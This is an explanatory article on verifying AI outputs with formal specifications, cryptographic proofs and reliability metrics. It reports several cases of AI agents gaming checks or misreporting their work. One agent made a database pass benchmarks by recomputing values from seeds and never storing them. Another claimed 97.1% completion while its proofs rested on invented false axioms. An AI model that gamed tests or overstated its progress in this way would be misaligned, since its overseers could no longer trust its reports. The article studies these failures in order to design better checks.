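# Verifying AI Outputs Against Formal and Cryptographic Specifications

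## What a guarantee about an AI system's output consists of

Verifying an AI system's output means getting evidence about it that doesn't depend on trusting whoever supplied the output. The output may be a paragraph of text, a program, or an action such as a payment. The recipient usually sees only the result, because a company runs the model on its own machines. The model also consists of billions of numbers and can answer the same question differently tomorrow. Two branches of computer science offer stronger evidence than a good track record. In formal verification, engineers write down what a system must do in a language precise enough for a machine, then prove that the system does it. In cryptography, researchers have built protocols that let one computer check that another carried out a computation correctly. A guarantee from either branch covers an exact claim, and much of the difficulty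 is identifying that claim.

### Three questions that people run together

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's record to a remote language model, which proposes a drug dose. The hospital has approved one particular model and has a rule that no dose may exceed the maximum listed for the patient's weight. Someone who asks "can we trust this dose?" could be asking whether the approved model produced it, whether it meets the rule, or whether the rule achieves the hospital's goal of keeping the patient from harm.

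The answers are independent. The approved model can propose an overdose, and a cheaper model substituted for it can propose a dose well within the limit. A dose within the limit can still injure a patient with failing kidneys, because the limit depends only on weight.

Even a claim about which model ran must be stated carefully. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving that a large language model produced a given text, builds the claim from a short value that pins down the model's weights, the settings for choosing words, the prompt, the generated text and a random number from the client. The seed for the model's random choices comes from a hash of all of these except the generated text, so the provider cannot try seeds until it likes the answer. The claim also includes the rule for when the text stops. Without that rule, any opening part of a valid answer would also count as valid, and the provider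 could cut answers short.

The proof concerns a mathematical encoding of the model, and someone has to show separately that the encoding matches the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes another such system, treats the proof and the match as two obligations. It adds that proving a standard version of the computation yields this text is no evidence that the provider's ordinary run took place.

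None of this addresses the overdose, for which the hospital needs evidence about the dose itself. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that AI agents attach to selected actions a cryptographic proof that the action satisfies a written policy. Such a proof does not show that the policy was chosen wisely, and Gabbay holds that mathematics, logic and cryptography alone cannot establish this.

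The main methods line up with the three questions unevenly:

| Method | Which computation ran? | Does the output meet the rule? | Does the rule secure what people want? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference run: run the model again on trusted equipment and compare | Yes, if runs are repeatable | No | No |
| Attestation: a processor signs a statement about its software | Yes, if the chip is trustworthy | No | No |
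| Proof of inference: a cryptographic proof that a particular model computed the output | Yes | No | No |
| Proof about the network itself | No | Yes, for all inputs in a stated range | No |
| Runtime check: test each output before it takes effect | No | Yes, for that output | No |
| Proof about code that an AI wrote | No | Yes, for every run of the code | No |
| Testing and human review | No | For the cases tried | In part |

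The right-hand column is nearly empty because what people want becomes a mathematical object only when somebody writes it down, and it is then another rule.

### Deterministic, predictable, reliable, verified

A system is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing framework for language-model services, uses separate notation for deterministic functions and for functions whose results vary with the hardware, for instance because a graphics processor runs many calculations in parallel. Determinism makes checking easier, since a second run should match the first exactly. A deterministic model can still be unreliable, for example if it gives the same wrong drug dose every time.

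A system is predictable if people can tell in advance what it will do, and above all where it will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accuracy score cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. An agent that fails on every handwritten form is unreliable but predictable, so its users can keep handwritten forms away from it. A deterministic model can also be unpredictable. The paper uses the phrasings "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", and a model might handle one but fail on the other in every run, without anyone having guessed this beforehand.

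*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses the engineering definition of reliability, which is that a system performs its intended function over a stated period under stated conditions. A claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions and some evidence, and the evidence may no longer apply after a change to the model, the prompt or a tool. An assistant that words its medication advice differently each time but always gets the dose right is reliable without being deterministic. Pan and colleagues also count a case as a success if the system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the case to a person. More contentiously, they count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid.

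A system is verified with respect to a property when a sound check has established that the property holds. Verification covers only that property, so a program that always proposes a dose of zero is useless even though it provably never exceeds the maximum dose. A dosing calculator that has given correct answers for twenty years is reliable, but it is still unverified if no such check has been done.

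### Specifications, verifiers and certificates

A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, in a form that a machine can check. Each condition in it is a property, such as "no refund exceeds the amount paid" for an agent that handles refunds. The verifier is the program or party that decides whether a property holds. It often uses a certificate, which is evidence that is much easier to check than to produce. For example, two smaller factors of a huge number are a certificate that the number is not prime, because they can be multiplied in a moment even if finding them took enormous effort.

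Researchers in program verification turned this idea into a practical tool in the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed a way for an operating system to safely run code from an untrusted supplier, which Necula developed further in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The system's owner publishes a safety policy, the supplier provides a proof that the code obeys it, and a small, fast checker validates the proof before the code runs. The owner has to trust the checker and the policy, but not the supplier. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails, and any altered code that passes still obeys the policy. Necula considered this stronger than a signature from a trusted person, since trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

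A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim. It is complete if it accepts every true claim, given enough time or an honest prover (the party that supplies the proof). Either quality is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Tools designed primarily for safety are usually sound but incomplete, so they sometimes fail to confirm a property that holds.

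Interactive proofs, the other origin of the methods, gain a great deal by allowing a very small chance that a false claim is accepted. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, compared a traditional proof to one "written down in a book" and theirs to one "explained in class", where the listener can ask questions. Their first example concerns two kinds of number, but it works like a blind tasting. Someone claims that two drinks differ. The sceptic tosses a coin in secret, pours one drink or the other according to the result, and asks which it was. The sceptic has to trust only that the coin is random. If the drinks are the same, the claimant can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is below one in a million.

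Testing provides weaker evidence than either sort of proof because it checks a sample of cases, while a proof covers every case within its assumptions. For example, a program that returns the smaller of two 32-bit numbers should never return a result greater than the second number. Testing all 2^64 possible inputs at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The property can be proved in one line, because the program returns the second number unless the first is smaller.

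Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the texts that users might type into a language model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its public release. Test results also apply only while conditions stay the same. In the paper's example, a self-driving car's record of a million safe miles is weaker evidence of safety once human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars.

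Proofs have assumptions too. The one-line proof above assumes that the compiler translated the program correctly and that the processor compares numbers correctly. A proof's trusted base is everything that has to be right for its guarantee to hold. A proof replaces doubt about endless untested inputs with doubt about a list of parts that people can inspect.

### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest. *FIPS PUB 180*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies secure hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same digest or a message that produces a given digest. With these functions, any change to a message almost certainly changes its digest.

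A commitment fixes data without revealing it. A common method is to publish a hash of the data joined to a random value. The publisher can reveal the data later but cannot substitute different data. A provider can commit to a model's weights in 32 bytes, however large the model.

To create a digital signature, the holder of a secret key computes a value from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the secret key signed exactly that message. As Gabbay stresses, this establishes only the message's origin, so a message specifying an overdose can still carry a valid signature.

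Arithmetic modulo a prime replaces every number with its remainder after division by a fixed prime, so 22 becomes 5 modulo 17. Every result stays smaller than the prime, and division by anything except zero still works. Many cryptographic proof systems translate computations into this arithmetic.

A randomized check can be much smaller than the thing it checks. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) gives the example of two people who want to know whether their long files match. They treat each file's characters as the coefficients of a polynomial, pick a random number r, and compare the polynomials' values at r. For the three-character files (3, 1, 4) and (5, 1, 3), working modulo 17, they compare 3 + r + 4r² with 5 + r + 3r². These are equal only when r is 6 or 11, so a random r reveals the difference with probability 15/17. In general, the polynomials for two different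 files of n characters agree for at most n − 1 values of r. With a million characters and a prime just above 10^12, the chance of missing a difference is below one in a million, and one person sends the other only two numbers of about 40 bits each. They must choose r after the files are fixed, because someone who knew that r would be 6 could prepare (5, 1, 3) to pass for (3, 1, 4).

A succinct proof applies such random checks to a whole computation. The proof is short and takes much less work to check than redoing the computation, but much more work to produce. Most succinct proofs are what cryptographers call arguments, meaning that convincing "proofs" of false statements exist but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing power. The difficulty of finding one is a mathematical assumption, and such assumptions can be wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December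 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards. If an argument rested on a broken assumption, its verifier would accept forged proofs along with genuine ones, and nobody could tell them apart.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that its statement is true. In Thaler's example, Alice publishes the hash of a password and later proves that she knows a password with that hash, without revealing the password. A provider can likewise prove that the model it committed to produced an output, without revealing the model's weights.

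Hardware attestation is a signed statement by a processor about which software it is running. *RFC 9334*, published by the internet standards body IETF, describes the general arrangement, in which a machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and another party relies on the result. The user has to trust the chip and the company that made it, because attestation provides no proof about the computation.

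### Whom the check guards against

How strong a check has to be depends on who might be at fault. Thaler gives the example of a business that sends its data to a cloud provider, asks for a computation, and wonders whether the answer is correct. The provider may have dropped some data, suffered a fault, or lied.

A provider that is merely careless might load an outdated version of the model or overlook a chip that occasionally corrupts a number. These errors occur regardless of how the runs are checked, so someone who repeats a random sample of them will find the errors if they are frequent enough.

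A dishonest provider might bill for a large model but run a small one except when it expects an inspection. Because the provider can adapt in this way, soundness has to hold against any strategy it could devise. This is why protocols make the provider commit to its model before it learns what the verifier will ask.

Sometimes the provider is honest and ran the right weights, but the user distrusts the model itself. A proof of inference doesn't help the hospital in that case, because it would only show that the model produced the overdose. The check has to address the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues (2025), in which a trained model has to convince a fixed verifier of each answer through an interactive exchange. Soundness holds against every prover, regardless of how it was trained. The model's ability to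 convince the verifier has no such guarantee. Developers measure it over a distribution of inputs, so the model may have the right answer to a particular question and fail to prove it.

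## Writing the specification

Ordinary logic can express many rules about a single output, but rules about the order of an agent's actions, or about how one run compares with another, need extra notation.

### Kinds of property

The easiest requirements to state concern only the form of the output. A grammar G is a set of rules for building strings, and L(G) is the set of all strings that those rules can build. The requirement on an output y is

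y ∈ L(G)

where ∈ means "belongs to". The hospital from the earlier example could demand a number followed by "mg", so that "40 mg" passes and "about forty" fails. "40000 mg" also passes, because the rule covers only form.

Input-output correctness ties the output to the input. Programmers usually write it as a contract. A precondition P describes the inputs for which the program has to work, and a postcondition Q describes the acceptable outputs:

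∀x (P(x) → Q(x, f(x)))

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a data compression program with a proof that decompress(compress(x)) = x for every input x. A program that compressed nothing would also satisfy this specification, so the developers measure speed and size separately.

Some requirements concern stability. A speck of noise in a photograph of a mole should not change the diagnosis. For a classifier f and a particular input x, that is

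∀x′ (‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε → f(x′) = f(x))

where x′ is any other input, ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two, and ε is the largest change that should make no difference. For images, the distance could be the largest change in any pixel's brightness, and researchers can sometimes prove the property for a whole network, as a later section explains. Text has no comparably good distance. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that ought to change the answer.

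An AI agent works in steps, such as tool calls, and the sequence of its steps is a trace. Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to positions in a trace. G p means that p holds at every step from now on, and F p means that p holds now or at some later step. A requirement that every request gets a reply becomes

G (request → F reply)

No finite log can violate a formula that only requires a reply eventually, because the reply might still come after the log ends. Engineers who want to detect violations therefore add a deadline. In signal temporal logic, a variant of temporal logic for quantities that change over time, they can write `F[0,60] reply`, which means a reply must come within 60 seconds.

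For some harms zero is out of reach, and the requirement has to be a bound on probability. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. One way to write it is

P₁(F harm) − P₀(F harm) ≤ δ

where P₁ is the probability if the system acts, P₀ the probability if it does nothing, and δ the extra risk that people will accept. The subtraction matters for something like a power grid, which can black out with or without an AI controller. Both probabilities have to come from a model of the grid.

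Finally, some properties compare several runs. "The same question gets the same answer" is

∀t₁ ∀t₂ (question(t₁) = question(t₂) → answer(t₁) = answer(t₂))

where t₁ and t₂ are any two runs of the system. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. Nobody can find a violation by looking at one run, so a checker has to keep records of earlier runs or run the system twice. Someone also has to decide what "same" means. Identical text is easy to test for, but treating "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same question requires a definition of sameness, which is a small specification of its own. Some definitions of fairness have this form too, with two applicants in place of two runs.

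### A refund agent

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent reads messages, looks up orders, verifies identities and issues refunds. The shop has three rules for refunds. A refund may not exceed what the customer paid, the order must be at most 30 days old, and the agent must verify the customer's identity before issuing the refund.

The rules about amount and age fit in first-order logic, which has variables for objects and the symbol ∀ for generalizing over them:

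∀r (Refund(r) → amount(r) ≤ paid(order(r)))

∀r (Refund(r) → date(r) − date(order(r)) ≤ 30)

The variable r stands for any transaction in the shop's records, and Refund(r) is true if that transaction is a refund. The function order(r) gives the order the refund belongs to, paid gives what the customer paid for an order, and amount gives the size of the refund. The function date numbers the days consecutively, so subtracting one date from another gives an age in days.

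The rule about identity concerns order in time, so it needs temporal logic:

(¬refund) W verified

The symbol ¬ means "not". In this formula, refund is true at a step where the agent issues a refund, and verified is true at a step where an identity check succeeds. W is the operator "weak until", which requires the left side to hold at every step before the right side first becomes true, and forever if it never does. The trace "look up order, verify, refund" satisfies the formula, while "look up order, refund, verify" violates it at the second step. The ordinary "until" operator, U, would be a mistake here because it also requires the right side to become true eventually. The agent would then violate the formula if a customer only asked about opening hours and no identity check took place.

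The formulas look like faithful copies of the rules, but they let a good deal through. An agent could refund £60 twice on a £100 order, since neither refund exceeds £100. The shop has to limit the total instead:

∀o (Σ amount(r) ≤ paid(o))

where o is any order and Σ adds up all refunds r with order(r) = o. A refund of −£50 also satisfies the original formula, and might charge the customer if the payment system accepted it, so the shop should add amount(r) > 0. The identity formula has a different hole. If one trace covers several customers, verifying any of them unlocks refunds for all. Writing ∀c ((¬refund(c)) W verified(c)), with c for a customer, closes it.

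Logic can't settle whether the age rule's 30 days start at purchase or at delivery. The formula also counts to the day of the refund, so a slow agent can make a valid request invalid. Someone at the shop has to decide whether that is acceptable. The shop may think of other rules only later. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) remark in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that people may recognize the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

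### What resists formal statement

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems return answers with machine-checkable proofs that they comply with published rules. They built versions for tax computation, autonomous vehicles and recommendations. The method covers rules that a program can always settle as true or false, including signal temporal logic over a limited period. It does not cover free-form prose, whether the inputs are authentic or whether the specification itself is correct.

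Honesty shows why such exclusions are hard to avoid. A natural attempt is to require, for every statement p,

G (asserts(p) → believes(p))

so that the agent asserts only what it believes. Extracting assertions from prose is already difficult, because a sentence can be literally true and still mislead. The larger trouble is that beliefs don't appear in the trace, and researchers have no agreed definition of what a language model believes. Replacing belief with truth gives a different property, since an honest agent can be mistaken. The checker often can't see the truth either. "Your refund will arrive by Friday" depends on a bank's computers.

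A specification can cover part of honesty, though. If the agent writes "I have looked up your order", the trace shows whether it did. The rule is G (claims_lookup → O lookup), where O means "now or at some earlier step". The shop still needs a reliable way to recognize the claim in the agent's wording.

Harmlessness depends on context. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a drug, and a poisoner may type the same question. A formula over the question and the answer can't distinguish the two cases. Mathematics has some of the same trouble. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the meaning of a mathematical statement depends on the surrounding material and on unstated conventions.

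People can recognize a well-written letter without being able to state a rule for what makes it good. Developers usually substitute something measurable, such as sentence length or a score from a model trained on human ratings. The requirement score(y) ≥ 0.8 is precise, but it specifies the scoring model's output rather than the quality of the prose. Krentsel and colleagues note that a model trained on people's past judgements could match all of them and still differ from people's judgements on new cases.

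### How specifications go wrong

In November 2026, Lorica's *One question I'd ask every team building agents* retold a story from a conference talk by computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the database passed its tests, but the agent had "stopped storing data".

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write key-value stores, which are databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about twelve rounds without progress, one store's throughput jumped roughly sixfold on a standard benchmark. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handled reads. The benchmark computed each test value from its key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this, so it stored a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the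 value whenever the benchmark read that key. Every returned byte was correct, although the database never stored the values.

Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original experiment, attribute this partly to a missing requirement, because nobody had written that the store must preserve arbitrary values, and partly to the benchmark's predictable data. But Liu and colleagues did check that a read returns the last value written. That requirement would have excluded the trick if it had been stated for every possible value. There are 2^128 possible 16-byte seeds and 2^800 possible values of 100 bytes, the size in the paper's sample specification, so almost no values have a seed that reproduces them. Liu and colleagues recommend adding randomness that the agent can't see to the test values, and running tests such as restarting the database.

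They also describe a simpler omission, in which the specification set a memory budget of 8 GB but didn't mention headroom. The agent's first workable database used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test's start. Any experienced engineer would have left some room. When the researchers added a headroom field to the specification, the same agent left about 15% free.

A specification can also be vacuously true. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Suppose the payment system logs refunds under the label "reimbursement", while the shop's formulas look for "refund". No transaction ever matches, and all three rules hold for any agent whatsoever. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, check contracts for the two extreme forms of this defect:

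P ≡ false or Q ≡ true

where ≡ means "is equivalent to". If no input satisfies the precondition, or every output satisfies the postcondition, any program at all fulfils the contract.

Sometimes a definition doesn't mean what its name suggests. A predicate called "verified" might be true as soon as a customer types any email address. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a mathematical example in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The theorem is that a continuous function f on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, attains a maximum. A correct version requires one point x with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If a translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts a proof of either version, and the theorem's name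 doesn't show which one was proved.

Language models introduce errors of their own when they translate. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish and colleagues (2026) gave a translation model the deliberately wrong step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true and the false step becomes provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reproduce this example in *The proof is in the spec*. Cornish and colleagues call this kind of error silent correction. They found high levels of it in every model they tested that was specially trained for translation, and significantly lower levels in general-purpose models.

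Requiring a translator to produce valid code can lead it to silently correct errors in the source. In *LeanSide* (2026), which presents a system for checking students' proofs, experts compared the formal version of each step with the student's own. They judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical failure, a student forgot to transpose a matrix, Lean rejected the resulting expression, and the system revised it until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake. Similarly, a translator that silently resolved a contradiction in a shop's refund policy would leave the shop unaware of the problem.

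### How often models translate requirements correctly

The most direct measurement comes from *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, May 2026), which gave six models 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. For each problem, the models had to write a precondition and a postcondition in the notation of Verus, a tool for proving that Rust programs meet such conditions. The researchers then ran each specification on the site's official test cases and on "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs.

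| Model | Problems with a specification that passed every test |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% |
| Three open-weight models | 21.5–25.5% |

These figures measure knowledge of Verus as well as the ability to specify a problem, since the open-weight models often failed by writing invalid Verus code. A wrong specification also did not always mean that the model had misunderstood the problem. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote wrong specifications for 187 problems on which the researchers could fairly test its ordinary programming, and it solved 153 of those problems in ordinary code.

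The paper illustrates the typical mistakes using the task of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the leftmost 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that requires only a position containing 20 is too weak, because position 3 also satisfies it. A precondition that requires strictly increasing numbers is too narrow, because the proof then doesn't cover lists with repeats, such as this one.

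Wang and colleagues applied stricter checks in October 2026 to 13,716 files in which models had written contracts together with programs and proofs. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% were flagged by none of three checks: a vacuity check, a set of test cases and a comparison with a reference contract. Passing the tests was fairly weak evidence that a contract was good, since Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63.2% of the contracts that passed. The share of good contracts may be higher than these figures, because failing to prove two contracts equivalent doesn't show that they differ, and some of the references were doubtful.

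AI models also have to describe existing systems, and they can reproduce what they have read instead of describing the system itself. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a distributed database that uses the Raft algorithm, it produced essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. In the same project, leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on conformance to the real code.

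### Testing a specification

The most productive test is to look for bad behaviour that the specification permits and good behaviour that it forbids. For the refund agent, an engineer can use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to look for a short trace that obeys every rule but in which refunds on some order exceed the payment. The solver would return something like the two £60 refunds. The engineer should also search for a trace that obeys the rules and contains a refund, because if none exists, the rules forbid all refunds.

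Human adversaries also help expose faulty specifications. When Agarwal and colleagues scored GPT-5.3 Codex only on cases that a specification should accept, it passed on 77% of the problems. That fell to 58% when they added cases that a specification should reject, which came mainly from the hacks. Asking a language model to judge a specification takes less work than testing it but is less reliable. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 in which the tests had found a concrete error.

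In mutation testing, an engineer damages a working system on purpose and checks whether the damage violates the specification. If deleting the agent's identity check causes no violation, the identity rule is broken or vacuous. Another mutation sends the refund to a bank account other than the one that paid. All three of the shop's rules still hold, which reveals a missing requirement. Some mutations should pass, such as replacing "≤ 30" with "< 31" when ages are whole days, so a person has to review the mutations that pass. Cornish and colleagues use a similar idea to test translators. They introduce errors into correct steps of mathematical reasoning and check whether the translations can still be proved.

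Translating formulas back into plain language helps people who can't read them. Someone who hasn't seen the policy might render (¬refund) W verified as "the agent gives no refund until it has verified somebody", and the word "somebody" shows that verifying one customer would permit a refund to another. The translator should also see how the software computes "verified", since a reader who has only the name will repeat it. In *LeanSide*, translation from Lean back to ordinary language contributed to only 4 of the 40 unfaithful cases, so this direction may be safer. But a model that silently corrects mistakes when writing a formula could also do so when translating it back.

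In independent formalization, two people or models write the specification separately, and a prover tests whether the versions are equivalent. Krentsel and colleagues mention this as a method that researchers already use for mathematical conjectures. Wang and colleagues break the comparison into separate implications, so that a failure indicates where to look. With Q for the new postcondition and Q₀ for the reference, they try to prove both

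Q → Q₀ and Q₀ → Q

One example is a program that should return a shortest list from a collection. The generated contract required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1,2] and [3], it permitted the answer [9]. The generated contract does not imply the reference contract, so it is weaker.

A mismatch between two versions doesn't show which one is wrong. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of their 762 reference contracts for review and labelled 36 as probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to it. Two versions can also agree and both be wrong, if their authors misread the policy in the same way.

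This testing is useless if an agent can later change what it has to prove. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an early version of a system that writes proofs about cryptographic code. The agent reported that it had finished 97.1% of the work, but an audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had invented, 10 of which were false. The researchers had forbidden new axioms only in the prompt. They had enforced the rule against changing the specification with an automatic check, and that rule held through all 451 rounds.

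## Measuring how predictable a system is

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose agent will follow the shop's refund rules on its next run, but the shop can run the agent many times and count the outcomes. What the shop can predict from those counts depends partly on choosing the right measure and partly on arithmetic.

### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues derived twelve metrics for AI agents from four concerns in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

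| Group | Metric | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the longer sequence's length |
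| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities divided by their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by ordinary accuracy (at most 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool parameters change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions have different wording |
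| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
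| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, in tasks that have one |

If an agent attempts a task five times and succeeds every time, its outcome consistency score is 1. Four successes give p = 0.8 and a score of 0.6² = 0.36, and three give only 0.2² = 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is designed to measure consistency regardless of ability. Using only five runs somewhat overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but will average 0.2, since five runs can't split evenly and occasionally all agree. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains that an earlier formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so scores from the study's first version aren't comparable with the current ones.

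The same two runs can score high on one action metric and low on the other. If the refund agent does "look up order, verify, refund" in one run and "verify, look up order, refund" in another, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three, so the order scores only 1/3. Both runs obey the identity rule, so a shop that doesn't need to audit every step could ignore the low score.

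The robustness ratios compare totals. If new wording breaks ten tasks and happens to fix ten others, the score is still 1.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of refund requests. The first always reports 70% confidence, while the second reports 95% when it will be right and 30% when it will be wrong. The first agent is perfectly calibrated. The second scores about 0.88 for calibration, because it should have reported 100% for its successes and 0% for its failures. Yet the shop can use only the second agent's confidence to decide which refunds to review. The Brier score reflects both qualities, and the second agent scores much higher on it, at 0.97 to the first agent's 0.79.

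The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

### What fifteen models scored

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also served simulated airline customers in τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

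Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model output the most probable next token (a word or part of one) instead of sampling at random. Runs still differed for numerical reasons, which the next section explains. The researchers also injected faults into tool calls, changed data formats and had GPT-4o reword the instructions. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

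Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. On Princeton's dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and four of the 15 agents score 0.69. An agent would get about that score if three fifths of its tasks had the same outcome in all five runs and the rest were divided evenly between 4–1 and 3–2 splits. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The least accurate agent still scores 0.80 because it fails consistently.

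Calibration has clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has a discrimination score of 0.54, and random confidence ratings would score about 0.5. If a shop sent this agent's least confident refunds to a human for review, it would catch few more mistakes than if it chose refunds at random.

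Most agents scored close to the maximum for coping with faults, but the test exposed them to few errors. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software injects faults into 20% of calls, then retries each faulty call up to three times, with a rising chance of success. Only about 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) end in an error that the agent has to handle. Scores for coping with reworded instructions varied more, from 0.76 to 0.96.

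Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the shop's first formula is meant to prevent.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they tried only one scaffold (the software around the model) on each, and that a language model's safety verdicts can be unreliable. Running at temperature zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in use. An audit of the GAIA set-up found that agents could get the answers from a stored file or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and the final version blocks these routes. More capable models have appeared since the newest one in the study, so its scores describe a trend up to May 2026.

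### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an imperfect agent's accuracy doesn't show whether its failures are predictable or random. They agree that a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent, but they accept this as an argument for pursuing accuracy alone only in the limit of perfect accuracy.

Their own dashboard supports the objection more than this reply suggests. The four most accurate agents, at 75–80%, also score highest for outcome consistency. High accuracy forces some of this consistency, since at 99% accuracy the score can't be lower than 0.96, however the failures are distributed. Discrimination is a better argument for measuring reliability separately, because the three most accurate agents score between 0.54 and 0.66, below the next three, which score between 0.69 and 0.75.

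Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an essay about the study's first version, suggest that 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy would be enough for agents that act alone when the stakes are high. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, though they concede that a straight line through their first results would reach perfect reliability in three years.

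### Guessing instead of declining

A model that answers factual questions can decline when it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of whether models do this, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics such as law, health and software. Their employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

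The rate measures how often the model answers incorrectly when it should have declined to answer. It excludes questions the model answered correctly.

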